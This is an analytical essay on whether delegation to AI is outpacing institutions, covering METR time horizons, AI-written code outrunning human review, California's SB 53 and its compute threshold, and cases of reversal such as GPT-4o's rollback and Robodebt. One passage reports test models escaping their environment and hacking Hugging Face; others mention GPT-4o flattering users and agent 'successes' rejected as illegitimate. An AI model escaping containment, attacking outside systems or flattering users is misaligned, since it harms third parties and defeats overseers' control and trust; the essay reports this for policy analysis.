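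METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026. If the trend has continued, the best models of December 2026 can finish tasks that take a person about 60 hours. The 60-hour figure is an extrapolation. METR's tests contain few tasks that the newest models fail, and in October it still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without time horizons. METR says it has limited capacity and may measure some models late or skip them.

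Time horizons also overstate what an office could safely hand over. An agent that fails half the time is useful only if someone can easily tell which results are wrong. METR finds that the tasks models complete 80 percent of the time are shorter than those they complete half the time, but have been getting longer at about the same rate, so reliability is improving but the gap has not closed. Metavert also reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the apparent successes as illegitimate. Software tasks are also unusually easy to score, whereas no test suite can quickly establish whether an adjudicator should have believed a claimant.

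The acceleration doesn't seem to be specific to METR's tasks. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that in April 2024 the best score on this index began rising almost twice as fast as before.

### What people hand over

The number of users has grown much more slowly than the time horizon. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, compared with more than 800 million for ChatGPT in October 2025. At that rate, the number of users doubles in about 20 months, compared with four months for the time horizon. But user counts don't measure how much people delegate, since they include both people who ask for a recipe once a week and managers who have stopped reading job applications themselves.

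Anthropic's Economic Index comes closer to measuring delegation. It sorts conversations with the company's Claude models into automation, where a person hands over a task with little further involvement, and augmentation, where the person works on it with Claude. In a 2025 edition, Anthropic classed 77 percent of use as automation among businesses that had built Claude into their own software, compared with about half of use on its chat site.

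These shares did not rise as the models improved. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), the collaborative share rose slightly between November 2025 and February 2026, both on the chat site and in companies' own software. METR's trend implies that time horizons grew by about 60 percent over those three months. Anthropic had also found that in 49 percent of jobs, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, and it reports that this figure barely changed either. So people don't hand over work as soon as an AI system can do it.

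This is weaker evidence of slow delegation than it looks. If the automated share of conversations fell from 50 to 48 percent while total use grew by half, people would still be handing over 44 percent more tasks. The index also counts all conversations equally, so a three-minute job counts as much as a three-day one. The mix of users was also changing. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* notes that programming was moving from the chat site to Anthropic's programming interface. That could lower the automated share on the chat site without any programmer delegating less.

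People may also be able to delegate much more to AI than they do now. Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users for its June 2026 edition, and Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that roughly half of them thought AI could already handle at least half of their work tasks. The respondents had chosen to use Claude, and they were judging what AI could do rather than reporting how much they delegated to it. Still, if they are right, delegation could rise quickly through a change in habits or company policy, with no further progress in AI.

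### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on delegation inside an organization comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it goes in. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 before the goal was announced. The company labeled about 90 percent of them as AI-written, compared with very few before June 2025.

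AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised a developer's output by 46 percent. They consider the company a nearly ideal case because it was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit how much its developers could use. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code the company had started since 2022. The gain in older code was about 12 percent and could have been chance, and many government offices depend on code written long before 2022.

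More importantly, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the total had tripled, these percentages don't show how the counts changed. Reviewers were working harder, commenting on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The company measured success by output, which showed the speedup but not who was reading the code. Nevada's referees may face similar pressure when checking a ruling takes longer than producing one.

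When AI wrote more code than people could check, the company gave AI more of the checking. That may have been the right decision, though average review time still rose somewhat when developers adopted AI. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such figures miss many defects and maintenance problems. The study also ended in April 2026, too early to show flaws that take three years to cause problems.

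More code doesn't mean a similar increase in finished products. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't.* (2026) reports that, in the May 2026 version of their study, AI agents raised lines of code by 741 percent and software releases by 20 percent. An account that MIT's business school published in September gives increases of up to 180 percent for coding activity and 30 percent for releases. The figures differ partly because lines of code are only one kind of activity, but in both accounts releases grew much less than coding.

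Hyrax attributes the small rise in releases to the time people need for review. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organizations will slow AI's effects, though some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. Either way, delegation may have grown much more than releases did. For example, an unemployment office could have AI decide every claim without deciding more claims than before. Economic statistics would show almost no change, even though the staff had stopped making decisions.

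### From problem to rule

How long institutions take to respond depends heavily on when you start counting. The record below includes both quick and slow responses, and counts from the event or proposal that most clearly prompted each rule.

| Response | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy orders OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data | ChatGPT data leak, March 2023 | Order, March 2023 | 10 days |
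| US regulator declares AI voices in robocalls illegal without consent | Fake Biden calls, January 2024 | Ruling, February 2024 | 18 days |
| China regulates public chatbots | ChatGPT's launch, November 2022 | In force, August 2023 | 8½ months |
| US president orders developers of the largest models to report safety tests | ChatGPT's launch | Order, October 2023 | 11 months |
| California requires safety disclosures from leading AI developers | First bill, February 2024 | In force, January 2026 | 23 months |
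| EU sets duties for general-purpose models | ChatGPT's launch | In force, August 2025 | 32 months |
| EU regulates high-risk uses of AI | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2026 under the original law | 5 years 3 months |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Agreement to hold talks, November 2013 | Agreement to start developing rules, November 2026 | 13 years, with no rule yet |

The fastest responses used existing powers. The US Federal Communications Commission acted against AI-generated calls by ruling that an AI voice was an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law. Italy's privacy regulator applied European data law to ChatGPT, which was available there again within a month, after OpenAI made changes. In both cases one body could act alone on a specific, visible problem. The slowest responses needed many parties to agree on dangers that were mostly still in the future, and in the UN talks any country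 could hold the others back.

A rule made quickly may not last, either. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on the largest models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than fifteen months later. A law takes longer to pass partly because more people have to accept it, which also makes it harder for the next government to repeal.

The European Union started work on its AI Act early, but the law has been slow to take effect. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers later had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the first draft didn't cover. The Act came into force in August 2024. Its bans on a few practices took effect in February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. Rules for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them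 to as late as December 2027 for most such uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready.

Those high-risk rules would apply to an unemployment office because they cover systems that assess whether people are entitled to public benefits. They require that a person be able to oversee the system and override it. On the Commission's later timetable, the rules would take effect more than six and a half years after they were proposed. Europe noticed the problem early but had trouble turning a general principle into instructions that a company or an office could follow.

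The 13 years of UN talks are harder to interpret. Afterwards, governments gave experts two more years to draft a text and left open whether it would be binding. But some governments didn't want binding rules, so part of the delay was deliberate rather than a failure to keep up.

### California's second attempt

California legislated slowly but corrected course fairly quickly. In February 2024, Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to take precautions against catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and convened a group of experts. Wiener used their recommendations to expand another bill, SB 53, in July 2025, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. On METR's trend, time horizons grew about fortyfold between the introduction of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect.

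SB 53 is narrower. It requires developers to publish how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, they must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to the law, explains that lawmakers who act too soon may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way to avoid both problems, by first requiring companies to produce evidence that can guide later laws. This modest step is an example of muddling through at its best.

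California's AI safety law, SB 53, was meant to shorten the feedback delay, but it failed to do so in its first big test. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the Hugging Face hack fell outside the state's disclosure rules, so the public learned of it only because OpenAI chose to reveal it. The state said that the hack didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

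The correction began quickly. By August 21, OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, was asking California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. About eight weeks after the hack, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to write new safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. In November, Newsom announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight.

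Eight weeks is impressive, but that was only the time it took to order that rules be written, and the order won't protect people affected by the next incident if officials are still carrying it out. California moved this quickly partly because it had already considered and rejected a larger step. Wiener and others had worked out what stronger rules might look like, and Newsom could return to their work. Dror would probably have approved of developing bold options before anyone is ready to adopt them.

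Other governments can also save time by copying existing laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Copying spreads useful rules quickly, along with any gaps in them.

### The line at 10²⁶ operations

Lawmakers in California and the European Union both chose to define the most capable AI models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a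 tenth of California's.

Compute has advantages as a threshold. A developer can estimate it before training starts, while tests of what a model can do require a finished model. It is also a fairly simple number that outsiders can, in principle, check. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists these qualities among those the department must consider when it recommends changes to the definition. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) explains that any such line is hard to draw because one that is too broad subjects harmless models to needless regulation, while one that is too narrow misses dangerous models.

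On December 4, 2026, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic's chief science officer showed that the law's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations had become too narrow. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to OpenAI's suggestion of common limits on AI development, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer operations than that, including some that had advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually guessed higher, so training compute was harder to check than lawmakers had hoped.

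Anthropic may still be covered. A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that "most" allows for its largest models having used more compute, and that a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But duties for a particular model, such as publishing a transparency report before releasing it, depend on that model's own compute. A company could therefore have no legal duty to report on one of the most capable models in the world when releasing it, yet have to report on a less capable model that took more compute to train.

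The cause is the kind of change that Dror warned about. Compute was a good guide to ability while developers used similar methods, and then the methods improved. Suppose, for illustration, that each year developers need only a third as much computing to reach the same ability. A model that once took 10²⁶ operations would then take

10²⁶ ÷ 3 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁵

after two years. To keep covering models of the same ability, California would have to lower its line almost to the European one in that time, and Europe would have to lower its own just as far. If developers also train with more compute every year, some models will cross the old line anyway, which is presumably what lawmakers expected. Kaplan's account is that better algorithms have recently contributed more to progress than additional computing has.

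California has a procedure for correcting the definition, and its dates can be set side by side:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| June 1, 2026 | Deadline for public comments on its definitions |
| December 4, 2026 | Kaplan discloses that most of the year's Claude models fall below the line |
| January 1, 2027 | The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due |
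| January 1, 2028 | An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect |

The feedback delay was about eleven months and the response would take about thirteen more, so the wrong line would stay in force for about two years. The department is supposed to assess recent evidence, so it can presumably consider Kaplan's figures despite the June deadline. The legislature could also act sooner if two-thirds of each chamber agreed to treat the matter as urgent. But the most useful evidence arrived six months after the comment period closed and four weeks before the report was due, and only because a company decided to publish it.

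Lawmakers had considered a faster method. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 1047 describes an amendment that would have let a state agency update the definition of a covered model from 2027. For SB 53, lawmakers dropped the power to change the law's coverage by regulation. According to the Assembly's analysis of that bill, the Department of Technology may instead advise the legislature on whom the law should cover. Dropping the power was reasonable, because companies and voters may not want an agency to extend a law on its own, but it means that correcting one number takes a new act of the legislature.

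How quickly an institution makes a rule is a poor guide to how quickly it can fix one. The European Union took much longer to pass its law but can correct the law's threshold more easily. The Commission can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or member governments object, and can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

So far the mistake has been mild, because legislators can change a number in a statute and leading companies voluntarily publish a good deal about their models. It would be more serious if governments relied on compute for something hard to redo. backslashN worries about proposed international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large computing clusters. If developers can build a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor, inspectors could miss it even if they did their job perfectly.

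### Where delegation is ahead

Delegation to AI has most clearly grown faster than institutions have responded in software development. At He and colleagues' company, the share of changes written by AI rose from a small fraction to about 90 percent in roughly a year, and within the same period almost a third were going in without human review. The company is unusually keen on AI, so its speed is closer to the upper limit than to the average. Small steps should work well in software, because a developer can usually restore yesterday's version of a program in minutes. The slower danger is that developers lose the ability to understand code they no longer read, and the share of changes they undo does not measure that loss.

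Rules for the most capable models have also fallen behind. Within a year of taking effect, SB 53 had failed to cover a major incident and several leading models. In this case, the law fell behind AI capability and the conduct of a few laboratories, which are related to delegation but distinct from it.

For work in general, the evidence doesn't show that delegation is growing faster than institutions can respond. The automated share of Claude use was flat or falling in early 2026, while the models improved quickly. Three months of data from one company can't establish a trend, and the amount of work people delegate may be rising even if the share isn't. The figure of doubling every four months measures what AI can do, not how much work people delegate to it.

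Institutions have sometimes responded to narrow, visible harms faster than the technology spread. Regulators settled the legal status of AI robocalls in eighteen days, before most Americans had received one, although a ruling doesn't stop everyone who is willing to break the law. The response to autonomous weapons has been far slower, at thirteen years, but armies don't publish how many decisions they have left to machines, so outsiders can't calculate how far behind the rules are.

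Public agencies are the hardest case to judge. Europe's rules for AI in benefit decisions are late, but agencies have also been slow to adopt AI. Determining whether adoption is outpacing the rules would require figures that few agencies publish: the share of cases in which AI makes or recommends the decision, how long staff spend checking it, and how often they change it. Anthropic has begun to release comparable figures about itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its research AI performs and how well people oversee its agents, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. An unemployment office could collect the same kind of information from its own case files. If the time spent on each check and the number of changed decisions both fell every month, the manager would have to find out whether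 the system was improving or staff had stopped checking properly.

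## Whether delegation to AI has been reversed when it went wrong

If the manager found that staff had stopped checking the AI system's decisions properly, the office would have to take some of the work back. How hard that is depends on what it has to restore. A company can put back last week's software in a day, but a profession that has stopped taking beginners needs ten years to replace someone with ten years' experience. People have reversed some changes easily and others with difficulty, which grew the longer they waited. For several important changes, nobody has yet shown that reversal is possible, but they may still be reversible, because in most cases nobody has tried.

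### Bringing back a product

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users soon noticed that the new version flattered them and praised obviously bad ideas. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Reversing the update was easy because OpenAI still had the old version and nothing else had to change. Noticing the problem was harder. According to OpenAI, its automated tests looked good, and people who tried the update in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. If the flattery had been subtler, the ratings might have stayed good for much longer.

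Users also resisted a technical change when OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many had grown attached to GPT-4o's manner, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day of their protests, OpenAI promised to bring the model back for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite new protests, saying that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day.

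A small group who had come to depend on an OpenAI product delayed its removal by six months but couldn't prevent it. Their case shows how a change can become harder to reverse even when the software stays the same, though it doesn't amount to lock-in. The users would reasonably see it instead as a mistake by OpenAI that they got corrected in a day.

Companies have also taken work back from AI. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 call-center jobs because a new AI voice system had reduced the number of calls. The employees' union said calls were increasing and took the bank to a workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologized, admitted it still needed the jobs, and let the staff keep them. The bank reversed the decision after about a month, when the people who knew the work were still available, whereas after a year many of them would probably have been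 working somewhere else.

### Whether doctors keep their skill

The best evidence about skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the large intestine with a camera. Doctors record how often they find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers that began using AI at the end of 2021 to point out possible growths on the screen. The AI came on automatically on some days and was off on others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

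Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. Allowing for chance, the fall was between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

Doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations before AI was introduced. Afterward, they found them in 25.3 percent of examinations with AI, and about three points fewer without it. AI therefore seemed to improve detection if only the days with and without it were compared. The difference between 28.4 and 25.3 percent could be chance, but there is no sign that the centers were finding more adenomas than before.

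The study has serious weaknesses. It compared two periods, and the AI was not the only thing that changed between them. Poland suspended its national screening program on January 1, 2022, which let the centers see more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall in the detection rate after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The centers with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after a few lucky months. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other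 direct evidence of clinicians losing skill.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested what happens when doctors stop using AI. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a growth at least 5 millimeters across, so only the changes within each row of this table are comparable.

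| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (still using AI on other days) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no clear loss of skill in either Norwegian group. They suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. This is plausible, because doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, and attention should be easier to recover than knowledge.

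But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3 to roughly 23 percent, almost as large as the Polish fall. Those doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. All 13 doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so none of them had learned the job with AI from the start.

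Experienced doctors who use AI for a few months can probably recover any skill they lose. Nobody has shown this for people who have relied on AI for ten years. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now."

The Polish study also shows how slow feedback about skill can be. If AI did cause the decline, the doctors got worse within three months, but other hospitals could not read the results until August 2025, almost three and a half years after the study's last examination in March 2022.

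### Fewer beginners

An office can also lose a skill by not hiring anyone new, even if every current employee keeps it. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the others. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

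Most of the difference came from employers hiring fewer young people rather than losing more of them. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly work with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over the routine, easily checked tasks that used to justify hiring beginners, while making experienced people more productive.

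They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Part of the gap opened before ChatGPT, it shrinks when they account for the education different occupations require, and it is larger in their data than in national surveys. But the gap remains when they leave out technology companies, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

In France, too, *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, 2026), a post for the Banque de France, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, this amounts to 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But fewer people were also leaving their jobs, and firms that used AI intensively had about as many employees as other firms. Steady total employment can therefore hide a fall in hiring. The fall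 could also be due to fewer people leaving, since that gives employers fewer openings to fill.

Canadian studies give less reason to blame AI. The Statistics Canada report *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) found that, up to December 2025, employment generally grew whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. Businesses were hiring less, but Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* notes that this was true regardless of exposure. A newer Statistics Canada study found little evidence that AI was behind the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Norway is perhaps the best place to look for an early effect, because 35 percent of its workers used generative AI in 2025, the highest share in Europe. Researchers there found no evidence that AI had made young workers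 particularly vulnerable, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026).

It is therefore unclear how much of the decline AI has caused. A profession that hires fewer beginners will have fewer experts later whatever the reason, but the cause affects whether hiring recovers by itself. Employers who stopped hiring because of a trade dispute will probably start again when it ends, but those who stopped because AI does the beginners' work have no such reason to. Even if they did start again, they might find fewer applicants, because people have less reason to train for work they expect AI to take over, as Kulveit and colleagues point out.

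### Why a training route takes years to rebuild

An example with invented numbers shows why a shortage can appear so late and last so long. Suppose an office has 100 experienced adjudicators. Six leave every year, and the office hires six trainees to replace them. Trainees spend most of their five years of training on simple cases. Then AI takes over the simple cases and the office stops hiring. In the seventh year it notices a shortage and starts hiring again at twice the old rate.

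| Year | Experienced adjudicators | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | The office stops hiring |
| 5 | 100 | The last trainees finish |
| 7 | 88 | The office notices the shortage and starts hiring 12 people a year |
| 12 | 58 | The first new trainees finish |
| 19 | 100 | The office is back where it started |

For five years the decision seems to do no harm, because people hired earlier are still finishing their training. After the office corrects its mistake, the shortage gets worse for another five years, and full recovery takes twelve. Even this is optimistic, because 58 experienced adjudicators would be teaching 60 trainees by year 12, whereas 100 used to teach 30. The office would also have to take simple cases back from the AI system to give the trainees practice, which would slow it down while it was short of staff.

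One office could avoid most of this by hiring experienced people from elsewhere, but not if every office has made the same decision. The young people it turned away may not be available later either. CSLS (2026), a Canadian research center, points to a large body of evidence that people who enter the job market when demand is weak can earn less and have less work for years. They miss the early jobs in which people learn workplace skills and find out what they are good at.

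AI might also make training faster, which would shorten every delay in the table. The Norwegian trial gives only weak support for this. The less experienced doctors found more growths while they used AI, but once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well without it afterwards as they had before.

An office could keep hiring a few beginners it doesn't yet need, paying their salaries to keep open the option of taking work back from AI. Each year it doesn't hire them, the delegation becomes harder to reverse. Nobody knows whether a whole profession could rebuild its training after AI had taken over the beginners' work, because no profession has yet had to.

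### Robodebt

Governments have more experience of reversing older kinds of automation. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a program that compared two sets of records and did some simple arithmetic, which is not AI in the modern sense. The scheme therefore provides little evidence about how hard it would be to replace a system that exercises judgment, but it is much better evidence of how long a government can take to stop using a system that is harming people.

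The scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each two-week period, but the tax office had only annual figures, so the program often divided the year's income equally among 26 periods. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost the job and claimed benefits until June. The program would attribute A$1,000 of income to every period, including those in which the person had truthfully reported earning nothing, and calculate a debt. The person would then have to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

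Staff had used income averaging before, but had also checked individual cases. Automation removed most of this checking, and notices rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2014 | Government lawyers advise that averaging income in this way would not comply with the law |
| Mid-2016 | The automated system starts sending notices |
| December 2016 | Complaints become national news |
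| March 2017 | A tribunal member rules that a debt based on averaging is unlawful |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, criticizes the scheme |
| November 2019 | The government stops relying on averaging alone and concedes a court case |
| May 2020 | The government announces refunds |
| June 2021 | A court approves the settlement of a class action |
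| July 2023 | A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, publishes its report |
| September 2025 | The government agrees to pay another A$475 million in compensation |

The government received internal warnings before the system existed and public complaints within months of its launch, but took almost three more years to stop the system. By then, the government had wrongly claimed more than A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people.

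Officials could stop the calculations by instructing staff, so technology had little to do with the delay. But the government had counted the expected savings in its budget, and ministers had defended the scheme in public. When people won at the tribunal, the government didn't appeal. An appeal might have led to a court ruling that applied to everyone. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt couldn't learn from them. Lindblom's watchdogs complained about the damage, but they couldn't force a correction until somebody took the government to court.

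The government could stop sending notices at once. It could also repay the money, though this took longer and cost more because the scheme had run for years. But it could not undo all the harm the debts had done to people. The royal commission heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

A modern AI system might be harder to stop than Robodebt was. Lawyers could explain Robodebt's mistake in a sentence, and once the government had conceded the point in one case, the method was hard to defend in any other. If a system weighs the evidence differently in each case, a court may have no single rule to strike down, and people might have to challenge its decisions one by one. On the other hand, a good AI system might not have assigned a debt to someone who worked for half the year and was entitled to benefits for the other half.

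Australia could also go back to human assessment because its welfare agency still employed people who could assess a debt, and its lawyers, journalists and judges had not handed their own work to the same program. An office that had lost its experienced staff could face the same political delay and then also have to rebuild its training.

### Changing minds back

Beliefs might be harder to restore than any of these, since people who believe something false don't usually want to be corrected. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that chatbots could entrench false beliefs. Users express opinions, a company trains the next version of its chatbot on their conversations, and the new version repeats those opinions to users. They take this as independent confirmation, when it is partly an echo of what they said.

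Qiu and colleagues put this into a mathematical model in which many people and one AI system try to estimate the same quantity. The people collect evidence of their own but also listen to the AI system, which learns only from them. The group ends up confident and wrong if

number of users × weight the AI gives each user × weight each user gives the AI > 1,

where a weight of 1 means treating the other's view as being as reliable as one's own. With 100 users, both weights need to be only slightly above 0.1. With lower weights, the group eventually finds the right answer.

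This result depends on users never realizing that they are hearing their own opinions again. In the model, beliefs stay locked in only while people give the AI too much weight. If users began to trust it less and the product fell below 1, their beliefs could recover, because the old error would count for less in every round while their own evidence kept growing.

The researchers then simulated 100 people, each played by a small language model. The simulated people held opinions on topics taken from an online debating forum, such as whether population decline would be good for young people. In each round they consulted an "authority," which was the same model summarizing their opinions. On all four topics they converged on a view near one of the extremes. But they received no new evidence, and they were told how far to trust the authority, so real people might be harder to sway.

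The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analyzed about 840,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website, and measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the users' messages. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at each of three switches to a newer version. But over the whole year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures suggested less variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

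Qiu and colleagues call this preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Even a solid finding of less variety would not show lock-in, because people can bring fewer subjects to a chatbot without narrowing their opinions, and they can agree more because they have learned something true. To show lock-in, somebody would have to give users good evidence against a false belief and find that they couldn't be persuaded. Nobody has done that experiment, so it is unknown how reversible these changes are.

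### Lock-in across a whole society

No case so far shows that delegation to AI has locked in a change across a whole society. Each failure that people have tried to reverse involved a single product, employer or government program. People eventually reversed them all, though sometimes too late for some of those harmed.

These cases are good evidence that handing work to a machine is not always irreversible. They are weaker evidence about the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because the people who wanted each reversal still had some power. OpenAI's users could cancel their subscriptions, the bank's employees had a union, and Robodebt's victims could go to independent courts. None of these cases shows what would happen if AI had already weakened those protections.

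It is also too early to have seen the slower failures. If an office had stopped hiring when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and its training took five years, as in the example above, it would still have had a full set of experienced staff in December 2026. The number of experienced staff would not start to fall until the end of 2027.

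## Proposals for keeping steps correctable, and for taking large ones

An office that can't yet tell whether it is running out of experienced staff can still prepare by deciding now what would make it stop, arranging to hear about mistakes sooner, or keeping some people in practice. Most proposals for governing AI try to do one of these things, or to make the steps smaller or less frequent. A moratorium on superintelligence would forbid one kind of step.

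### Deciding in advance when to stop

An if-then commitment is a promise to put specific safeguards in place if an AI system turns out to have a specific dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers name these abilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. To test for this ability, a developer can have novices work through a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare the two groups' success rates.

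Such a promise helps institutions respond faster, because people argue about what to do before the result comes in. People who disagree about the future can also sign the same document, since nobody has to act until a model crosses the line. Sixteen companies made safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, according to Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. The best trial so far came in May 2025, when Anthropic put stricter security and filters around its new model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic hadn't established that the model could help someone build a weapon, but it acted because it could no longer rule this out.

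However, the companies can rewrite their own promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without similar safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. A promise to pause doesn't bring a correction any sooner if the company can change the conditions just before they are met. A defender could reasonably reply that one company's pause does little good while its rivals carry on, and that a published promise at least lets everyone see when a company backs out.

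The promises also depend on tests, because the safeguards never come into force if a test misses an ability. Open Philanthropy has warned that tests of AI capabilities aren't on track to do what people expect of them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

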